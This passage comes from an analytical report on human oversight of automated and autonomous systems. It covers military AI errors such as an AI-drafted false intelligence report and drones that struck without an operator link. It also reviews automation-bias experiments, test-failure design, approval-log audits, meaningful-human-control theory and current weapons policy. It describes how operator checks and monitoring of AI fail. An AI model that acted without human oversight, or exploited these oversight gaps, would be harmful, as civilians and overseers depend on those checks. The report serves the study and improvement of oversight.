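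### The Chinese ship

On 18 September, CNN reported another error from the same war. The US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, which misidentified the cargo and was "entirely false". Military aircraft were in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and one source thought the incident had almost started a war.

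It is premature to call this an apparent textbook example of automation bias, as Keating does, because CNN does not explain how the analyst used AI, what other evidence was available or how the error came to light. The analyst may have ignored contrary evidence or had none. Human checking may also have caught the error eventually, though dangerously late.

The case does suggest how AI output could escape scrutiny. The officers planning to board the ship would have received a report from a colleague, and procedures for checking a machine's recommendation may not apply to a document with a person's name on it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to explain where their information came from, but that AI makes it easier to sound confident while seeing less of the source. If approval screens show where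 each report came from, as the previous section proposed, they should also name any software that helped write it.

### Attacks that nobody can watch

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between operator and drone, so some drones complete the final approach by themselves. The Cipher Brief gives the danger to operators as another reason for autonomy. A Russian unit hunts them, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in a week. Ukraine's defence minister wants to remove all operators from the battlefield and eventually make drones fully autonomous, although fully autonomous weapons remain rare.

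When a drone loses its link, the operator can no longer see what is happening at the target. If jamming starts 2 kilometres from the target and the drone flies at 30 metres a second, the final approach takes 67 seconds. Someone walking at a normal pace can cover about 90 metres in that time, easily enough to enter the blast area. If the drone has no link for the last 20 kilometres, the operator's last image is 11 minutes old when the drone arrives, and a school bus may have stopped beside the target since then.

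Some attacks have reportedly left the choice of target to the drone. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the selected area. This appears to be the first known case of autonomous drones killing people, but the description of how they worked comes from Kokhanovskyy, who has reason to promote his product.

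There is better evidence for an attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, in which a Russian drone killed three civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. A forensic examination found that it was flying without any link to an operator and steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

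On this account, the drone hit something on the way to its target rather than mistaking the civilians for propane tanks, so more accurate target recognition would not have saved them. An operator with a working video link might have steered clear of the building or aborted, but this drone gave its operators nothing to watch, so their attentiveness after launch made no difference. People could control the drone only before launch, by choosing the target, route and area and deciding what it would do if it could not follow its route safely. Because it could not be recalled, a petrol station in a city was a poor choice of target.

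### Where the contrary evidence was

In most of these cases there was evidence against the attack, but the person deciding often could not access it.

| Case | Evidence against firing | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The wider picture of coalition air traffic | Headquarters and other units |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Signs that the missile track was false | The tactical director, according to the Army board; Hawley disagrees |
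| Iranian airliner, 1988 | The correct identity and a climbing flight path | The crew, on their own system |
| Minab, 2026 | A note that the site had changed; reported warnings of old data | An unconnected system held the note; commanders reportedly saw the warnings |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | A building in the way and people nearby | Nobody with a link to the drone |

None of these accounts describes an operator looking away from the screen, as the one in Tempe did, but it may still happen in war. Armed forces seldom publish recordings of where their operators were looking, and a failure that nobody noticed may never reach an inquiry. The cases are also all disasters or near-disasters, so they can't show how often oversight works. When an operator correctly refuses a target, usually nothing happens and no journalist hears of it. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer Keating mentions, is a rare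 exception. In 1983 he correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it to his superiors.

People also choose the wrong target when automation plays no part. In the same war in which Patriot shot down two allied aircraft, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, according to the Defense Science Board. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a decision he made as a platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two of his own Rangers.

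Ramos still wants people to decide whether to kill in ground combat, because he believes machines can't judge intent and context in such chaos. But he accepts that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. He had three reports that agreed and nothing to indicate they were wrong. The Tornado's attackers were in much the same position, with a computer's classification and no IFF response. No armed force has published the count needed to determine whether people or machines make fewer of these mistakes. It would have to cover the errors of both under similar conditions, as well as the attacks that people rightly refused.

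## Training operators and testing whether they catch failures

When evidence of a failure is visible, the operator still has to look at it and recognise what it means. Organisations train operators to do this, and the training usually includes a warning that the automation can fail.

### Warnings and real failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared only warning trainees that an automated aid could fail with also letting them experience failures. Twenty-three engineering students ran a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the others, it missed two of ten faults, and an experimenter gave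 them feedback on their own fault detection after each 20-minute unit.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent also missed it, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures in training. Those who had experienced failures had also checked more often before the aid failed, making about 19 requests for information a minute, compared with 14 for the others.

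The difference disappeared the next time the aid missed a fault, when 22 per cent of the warned students and 18 per cent of the others overlooked it. The warned students had apparently learned from a single real failure what the warning had not taught them, and it is better for operators to learn this in a simulator than while flying a drone over a town. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because the 18 per cent is two people out of eleven, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent.

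The training also worked only for the kind of failure it contained. At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and about three-quarters of the students followed that diagnosis, regardless of their training. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, trainees experienced wrong diagnoses but no missed alarms. Afterwards they checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Drone operators therefore need to practise with position drift that triggers no alarm as well as with a false "ready to release".

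In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested whether 88 students would follow an automated aid's wrong diagnoses, again after warning everyone. Of the students who had met a wrong diagnosis early in the session, 4.5 per cent followed one at the end, compared with 20.4 per cent of those who had not. It made little difference whether the aid had been right 5 times or 20 times in between. But the early failure came at most two hours before the later one, so the experiment doesn't show how much operators will remember months after training.

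The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since a few students followed wrong advice even after experiencing a failure. But they also suggest that the right training can make the error much less common.

A warning is weak partly because it states a possibility without a rate, and the operator's own flights then supply the rate. Imagine an instructor who says that an obstacle detector fails "occasionally". The operator thinks that this could equally well mean once in 50 flights or once in 5,000. After 200 flights without a failure, the chance that the higher rate is the true one has fallen from 50 per cent to

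0.98²⁰⁰ / (0.98²⁰⁰ + 0.9998²⁰⁰) ≈ 2%

so the operator has good reason to stop worrying. The warning also gives no idea of what a failure looks like on the screen. A simulated failure does, and no number of perfect flights contradicts it.

### Doing the automated task by hand

An organisation can also hand an automated task back to the operator from time to time. *Adaptive automation* is a system that shifts tasks between person and machine during operation.

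Switching between automation and manual control might itself harm performance, and Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested for this in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four people steered, watched gauges and managed fuel on a computer. Most of them did everything by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten, and then did everything by hand for another ten, completing this cycle four times. Their performance showed no lasting drop after they returned to manual control. They tended to do better at the other tasks while one was automated, though this benefit shrank with practice.

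In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested whether briefly returning to manual control improves monitoring. People who controlled the gauges manually for ten minutes in the middle of a session later caught more of the automation's failures than people whose gauges stayed automated throughout. But the laboratory sessions were short, and the 1992 report had left open what happens when automation runs for a long time between periods of manual control, as it does on most drones.

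The method of timing switches between manual and automatic control seems to matter little. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues let some students' brain waves switch a steering task between the two modes, while other students received the same schedule regardless of their own brain activity. The groups performed about equally well, although students prone to complacency had better situation awareness when their own signals controlled the switching. In a second experiment, students who could turn on the automation with a button managed fuel worse, and found the work harder, than students who had the same schedule imposed on them. On this evidence, an organisation can start with a timetable, which is much cheaper than a brain-wave headset.

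This remedy doesn't require operators to steer a drone by hand, because the task that people took back from the automation in the 1996 experiment was monitoring. A delivery company could hide the drone's reported position for ten minutes every two hours, about 8 per cent of the operator's time, and ask the operator to work it out from the camera. The software would keep navigating and check the answers. Reviewers of proposed attacks could work through a batch of old footage with the software's labels hidden. No trial has tested either exercise, so an organisation that adopts one should compare detection rates before and after.

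### Accountability and a second person

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used their simulated cockpit to test whether people check more when they have to answer for the result. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not. Accountability for other things, such as response time, did not have the same effect. An organisation that judges its operators by flights completed per hour is therefore holding them accountable for the wrong thing if it wants them to catch failures.

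The students expected to justify themselves soon after a short session, which is a stronger incentive than an annual appraisal. An earlier experiment by the same group found no benefit from telling professional pilots that they were accountable. But pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Accountability for accuracy also has to cover good advice that the operator rejects. Otherwise, operators can best avoid blame by rejecting every target and sending every drone home.

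Mosier and colleagues reported in 2001 that crews of two professional pilots were about as prone to automation bias as pilots flying alone. Skitka had found a similar result with pairs of students. Both findings fit the earlier doubt about whether two people at the same screen watch independently.

Motivation also depends on how reviewers do the checking. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the system was weak and concentrating on borderline cases. That approach is sensible for marking exams, but software can be wrong about a target while reporting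 high confidence, and such an error would not appear among the borderline cases. Reviewers who concentrate on known weaknesses should therefore also see a random sample of everything else.

### Practice against skill loss

An operator who notices a failure must also remember how to deal with it. Some of the best evidence that automation weakens skills comes from medicine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy clinics that introduced software to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After the software was introduced, the share of examinations without it in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' effort may have contributed to the fall.

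Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew an approach by hand. Pilots are well aware of this. Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline, and 85 per cent said that they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed. But people tend to overstate their good habits, and hardly anyone was keeping track of this one. The FAA urged airlines to include more manual flying in 2013, and three years later a government auditor found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

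According to Gan and Gan, the US nuclear regulator requires reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to remain active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test and practise specified emergencies every year.

Copying the rule on shifts would do little for drone operators, who could complete every required shift without diagnosing anything. Airline pilots who rely on automation keep their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, and many drones aren't flown by hand at all. Operators should therefore spend most of their practice hours on diagnosis. An instructor could freeze a simulator and ask which component has failed and what the drone will do if the operator cuts the radio link. The pilots at Nogales and in the Global Hawk crash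 both needed to know what their drones would do if they cut the link.

Gan and Gan also modelled why organisations let practice lapse. While a good automated checker is working, extra human skill catches few additional errors, so practice no longer seems worth its cost. In their simulation, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 per cent when it first fails. With a much better checker, the figures are 99.3 and 21.5 per cent, because the organisation has stopped practising. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and were not measured in a real workplace. The pattern resembles Endsley's conundrum, but it results from a budget decision and can occur even when everyone is attentive.

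Retraining after the checker has failed comes too late for the cases that arrive in the meantime. If people lose 10 per cent of a skill each month and new training first helps in the fourth month after the failure, they go through three months of loss before then. To end that period with a skill level of 1, they must begin it with

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37

or 37 per cent more than the job requires. Rejecting more cases is a quicker stopgap. In the simulation, when the organisation with the better checker accepts false alarms on 20 per cent of sound cases instead of 5, its detection at the start of a failure rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. A delivery company whose obstacle detector is down could similarly send drones home on slighter doubts than usual, or stop flying until it works again.

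### Inserted test failures

Airports give their X-ray screeners practice at spotting rare threats during ordinary work. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who presses the threat button learns at once that it was a test, and one who lets the bag through learns that they missed it. This gives the airport a detection rate for each screener, which it couldn't get from real bombs because they are too rare.

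The false images also mean that screeners see apparent threats more often, which affects their attention. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Similarly, if a drone really fails once in 1,000 hours and tests raise the apparent rate to once in 10 hours, the earlier formula for how often an operator should look reduces the best interval from an hour to six minutes. This assumes that operators mind missing a test as much as missing a real failure.

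At those rates, about 99 of every 100 failures that the operator sees are tests, so the operator could easily mistake a real one for a test. The only safe rule is to respond fully to every failure until the system reveals that it was a test. A screener can easily follow this rule, because responding only means pressing a button and holding back a bag. On a live drone, responding fully to an engine failure may mean landing in the nearest field, which is itself dangerous when the engine is fine. A false engine reading could also hide a real one.

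Simulators are better suited to inserted failures, because the operator can carry out the whole response without endangering anyone. Review queues also suit them, because a reviewer can quickly reject a planted case and move on. If the queue contains proposed attacks, the system must make it technically impossible for a planted target to reach a weapon, even if every reviewer approves it. Planted records must also stay out of other databases, where a planner could mistake them for real intelligence. During a rushed campaign, planted cases would take up time that reviewers need for real proposals, so it is safer to put them in a batch of old cases than in the live queue.

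Planted failures measure only how well operators detect the kinds of failure someone thought to plant. Operators also learn to recognise the images in a small library, so the organisation has to keep adding new ones, preferably from its own near misses.

### How many surprise failures a test needs

Suppose that 29 operators each meet one surprise failure in a simulator, and all of them catch it. If operators missed 10 per cent of such failures, the chance of this result would be

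0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

If operators catch all of roughly 30 test failures, the organisation can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 10 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below any small value *m* takes roughly 3/*m* failures with no misses.

| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed if operators miss none | Failures needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
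| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A test that permits no misses will fail many good operators. Operators with a true miss rate of 5 per cent have only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 failures in a row. An organisation able to run a larger test should do so and decide beforehand how many misses it will accept. It must not keep testing until the results look acceptable.

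The failures also have to surprise the operator. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the share of warned students who overlooked a missed alarm fell from 80 to 22 per cent after one such failure, so giving the same operator 29 failures in a month would mostly measure how that operator behaves when expecting failures. Giving one failure to each of 29 operators avoids this, but the result describes the group and cannot show that any particular operator reliably catches failures.

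Announced tests overstate performance because operators who know a test is coming sleep well beforehand, put their phones away and look at the camera far more often than usual. The results show how well operators can perform at their best, which is useful, but a safety case also has to show how they perform on an ordinary day. To measure that, the organisation has to hide each failure in a long, dull simulator session. At one failure per four-hour session, testing 29 failures takes 116 hours. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 per cent would take almost 1,200 hours, so a claim that operators catch 99 per cent of rare failures should be backed by a very large test.

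False alarms need counting as well, because an operator who reports a failure every minute will never miss one. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure of how well someone tells failures from normal cases:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. An operator who catches 90 per cent of failures but also raises the alarm in 40 per cent of normal cases scores about 1.5. One who catches 80 per cent with false alarms in only 5 per cent scores about 2.5, and so is much better at telling them apart. Gan and Gan also suggest testing the same people with the automated checker switched off. The difference between the two scores shows how much of their performance would disappear with it.

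### What approval logs can prove

An armed force can learn about its operators without testing them, from how many proposed attacks they reject. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the operator rejects 20. Even if every rejection was correct, the operator caught only 20 of the 50 errors, or 40 per cent. This limit applies whether or not a written procedure requires the operator to verify each target carefully.

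The true figure may be much lower, because some of the 20 rejected proposals may have been right. A second team can check the rejected proposals and a random sample of the approved ones. If 12 of the 20 rejected proposals and 8 of 200 sampled approvals turn out to be wrong, then about 39 of the 980 approved proposals were probably wrong, and the operator would have caught about 12 of 51 errors, or 24 per cent. Because the sample is small, the real share could be anywhere from about 14 to 41 per cent, but even 41 per cent is poor. The second team must have better evidence than the operator had, or it will repeat the operator's mistakes.

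If the required checks take 16 minutes and the log shows an approval after 20 seconds, nobody did the checks in that time. But an approval after 16 minutes doesn't prove that the reviewer did them, because the reviewer may have been away from the case. The log should record when a reviewer opened each case, when they were away from it, and whether someone else had already done part of the check.

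Records of which evidence an operator opened have the same limit. An operator who never opened the latest image could not have used it, unless a colleague described it. But of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end of the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, five had opened all the information they needed to recognize the error, and four of those five seem to have looked at it without really taking it in. Operators will also open more documents if they learn that supervisors count them.

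The three kinds of record are most useful together. If reviewers reject 5 per cent of proposals in the first hour of a shift but 1 per cent in the eighth, and they decide faster while the quality of the proposals stays the same, they are probably checking less. That is a reason to change the shift even before anyone knows whether they approved a wrong attack.

### Monitoring after deployment

These measurements go out of date as software updates change the errors operators have to catch, experienced people leave, and the fleet starts flying in new places. An organisation therefore needs to keep measuring once a system is in use, and to make someone responsible for doing so.

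On 14 October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. It surveyed those responsible for 10 AI projects, out of more than 300, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.

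A project team that doesn't know who will monitor its system has probably not arranged for anyone to collect the rejections, decision times and later-discovered errors that the calculations above require. Some of the projects were at an early stage, though, so "don't know" doesn't necessarily mean that nobody will monitor the system. The ten selected projects also can't show what happens in the other 290 or so. Even continuous monitoring may cover only the software, and none of the reported answers shows whether anyone measures how often operators catch the software's mistakes.

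The principles encourage monitoring, but they come from a memo that the GAO's review director told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, is not a department instruction. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office meant to help projects follow the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts as of February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. A working council meant to share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department told the GAO that closer cooperation could have eased problems they had during that time.

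The GAO recommended a charter for the council and enough staff for the office. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon agreed to both. But officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. By 22 October the department had carried out neither recommendation.

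## Judging whether a drone is under meaningful human control

Detection rates and approval logs show how well people check a drone, but not how much checking is enough. Campaigners and many governments want people to keep *meaningful human control* over weapons, meaning enough knowledge, time and power to decide on a use of force and answer for it. They disagree about what this requires in practice. One of the hardest cases is an operator who can stop an attack but no longer checks what the drone is doing.

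### Where the phrase comes from

The term "meaningful human control" spread from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper in which the British campaign group Article 36 examined its government's policy on armed drones. A minister had promised the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to go from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors, and thought this could be lawful.

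Article 36 replied that a person sets the mission of even a fully autonomous weapon, and that this alone is not sufficient control. It wanted three things for each attack. The operator and the planners must have *information* about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack with a positive *action*. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be *accountable* for the result.

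A veto procedure fails this test because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. A consent procedure can fail it too. One source described reviewers using Lavender who spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was a man. Such a reviewer takes a positive action but has little of the information the test requires. Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

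The group had asked for control over *individual attacks*, but others soon dropped those words. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that the term could then mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or each attack. A commander who can ground every drone in the fleet controls the system but may be unable to influence an attack already under way. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) found that "meaningful human control" still has no universally accepted definition and is not yet part of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

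### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out the leading theory of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go into the street and help a stranger but be unable to, and so lacks this kind of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a drone, its software and the people around it as a single process and set two conditions for it.

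The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If children are near the target, the system must register them, and it must not report children who aren't there. Tracking depends on how the system would respond if the facts changed, so a record of good results does not prove that it tracks the right thing. The philosophers' example is image software that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies. It actually relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

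The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not act at the last moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having decided to drink before driving.

A system can meet both conditions and still be used unlawfully. If a commander knows that a weapon can't distinguish soldiers from civilians and uses it anyway, the attack is under the commander's control, which is why the commander is guilty.

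### An attentive operator, a complacent one and a jammed link

Suppose that an armed drone is about to attack and civilians are near the target. The software stops the attack by itself with probability *s*. If it doesn't, the operator stops it with probability *d*. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that one of them stops the attack is

1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)

The table uses invented values of *d*, with 80 per cent for an attentive operator, 20 per cent for a complacent one and zero for one whose link is jammed.

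| Operator | Software can't recognise civilians | Software stops for civilians 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 98% |
| Complacent | 20% | 92% |
| Link jammed | 0% | 90% |

If the software can't recognise civilians, the operator is the only part of the system that responds to them, and complacency removes most of the tracking. Complacency removes much less of it when the software recognises civilians well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may track imperfectly and that someone must set a reasonable threshold, so their theory can't be used to determine whether 92 per cent is enough. The right-hand column also overstates tracking, because an operator who watches the same video as the software will tend to miss the same people. Nearby civilians are also only one reason to hold fire, since a target may surrender or no longer be worth attacking.

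Attention alone does not put an operator in control. The crew that shot down the Tornado paid attention to the track, but their equipment showed them almost nothing that would distinguish a friendly aircraft from a threat. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues more generally that requiring an operator "in the kill chain" is too loose, because this person often has little information and little time, and the way a system presents the information can introduce bias.

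Complacency undermines tracing when everyone relies on somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, so the tracing condition fails even though each person means well. It also fails if designers count on an operator to catch errors and the operator, like some students in Skitka's flight experiment, counts on the software.

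An attack can still be traced to a responsible person when operators are complacent. Suppose a commander has tested the operators, knows that they catch only 20 per cent of the software's errors, and accepts responsibility for sending the drone anyway. The attack then traces to the commander, who can also judge whether that detection rate is acceptable. An organisation that merely assumes its operators are attentive has no such person, so measuring the detection rate is part of having control as well as a way of checking it.

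When a drone's link is jammed, control has to come from decisions made before launch. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, reject this and insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda argued that NATO's targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under sufficient control even if nobody takes part in the attack, because commanders will use it only where it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who says a general would first have to know, among other things, how the weapon copes with the particular battlefield, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether anyone could deactivate it at once.

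A drone that an operator has aimed at a gun in an empty field might be under meaningful human control if the planners had good reason to expect that nobody would walk into the field during its last minute of flight. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, which hit a building near sheltering people, is harder to defend. Either its operators cared about civilians and its behavior did not reflect that concern, or they didn't care and its behavior matched their reasons. In the second case, the drone could have been under their control, and they would be to blame for the choice.

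### Applying the test to a delivery

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their theory to cover civil machines too, and used the self-driving car as an example. For a delivery flight, the relevant reasons include keeping clear of people and other aircraft, obeying the rules of the air and putting the parcel down where it will do no harm. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the theory bases control mainly on how well a machine's behaviour follows such reasons, and less on who is operating it from moment to moment. A delivery drone could therefore be under meaningful human control throughout a flight in which nobody touches the console.

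The drone with the drifting satellite receiver would fail the tracking condition because its autopilot follows the reported position, which usually, but not always, matches the true one. The drone could pass only if an onboard camera system or an attentive operator noticed when the two positions differed.

An organisation can also make the task easier for the drone. The philosophers suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. A delivery company could send its drones along a river instead of over a school, and lower parcels only into fenced areas. The drone then needs to respond to fewer situations, and the operator has fewer failures to catch.

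Under the tracing condition, the responsible person need not be the operator, who may be supervising 20 drones. It could be a safety manager who knows how the drone behaves when its position drifts, has seen test results and has approved the route on that basis. If the manager believes operators will catch the drift and the operators believe the software will, the flight does not meet the condition, even if nothing goes wrong.

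Deliveries can probably be under meaningful human control without live supervision more easily than attacks can. A company can list most of the reasons a delivery drone should respond to and test its responses in advance. An attacker has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. Article 36 argued that no formula determines when that harm becomes excessive, and that the law depends on people making this moral judgement.

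### What current policies ask of people

The US Department of Defense uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" instead of "meaningful human control". Its Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise that judgment. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every attack. It does require realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions.

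These requirements are useful, but a design that allows judgement does not ensure that anyone exercises it. An operator could approve everything unread while using a system that fully meets the design rule. The directive separately requires the people who use these weapons to take appropriate care, but it sets no detection rate or minimum review time.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without publishing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes a human in the loop as initiating actions today, and envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The report adds that, according to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. With AI initiating actions, operators would move from consenting to attacks towards vetoing them, so more wrong attacks would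 go ahead for the same operator effort.

The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war. A warning alone did little for the students tested by Bahner and colleagues, so commanders also have to give operators time to check that output and to practice with automation failures.

In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, but the department had not published a new directive by late September. Meanwhile, its plans for using autonomous weapons have advanced. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want a new command for unmanned forces to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Until the Pentagon publishes a replacement,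 outsiders can check its practice only against the 2023 directive.

Since 2022, British policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The government accepts either live supervision or limits that people set in advance, so the policy is looser than the minister's 2013 promise might suggest. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose the targets. One official argued that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". The proposal was under discussion in June, and other NATO countries were having similar debates.

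In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions would limit the type of target and the area, duration and number of attacks, and would keep such weapons away from places where civilians are present. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time, which is the only one of these requirements that depends on the operator's attention.

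### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is unusual among these rules because it names automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely on the system too much.

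Awareness is the weakest requirement on that list, because an organisation could claim to have met it with one slide in a training course. The requirement that overseers can detect anomalies is more demanding, because surprise tests can show whether they do. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An operator who needs a sales manager's approval to ground the fleet would lack that authority.

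None of this applies directly to the drones discussed here. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it leaves the design and production of unmanned aircraft and their remote-control equipment largely to EU aviation law. But when the European Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take Article 14 and its neighbouring requirements into account. A delivery company may therefore face similar demands under later aviation rules, and Article 14 is already a sensible list to check its consoles against.

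### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that agreement was in doubt on 4 September 2026, the last day of a three-year round of expert talks. The 128 member states agreed on a text that night, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

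Like *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the same group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, the text covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the final wording distinguishes between personnel identifying a particular group of targets themselves, such as one formation, and giving the weapon a category of targets to choose from. On this reading, a drone sent to attack three lorries that the operator has seen at a crossroads differs from one sent to attack any military lorry in the valley.

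The chair also stressed that a system's capability matters rather than its intended purpose. A drone with an automatic mode therefore seems to count as an autonomous weapon even while its operators approve each attack, so the label alone doesn't show how much they check.

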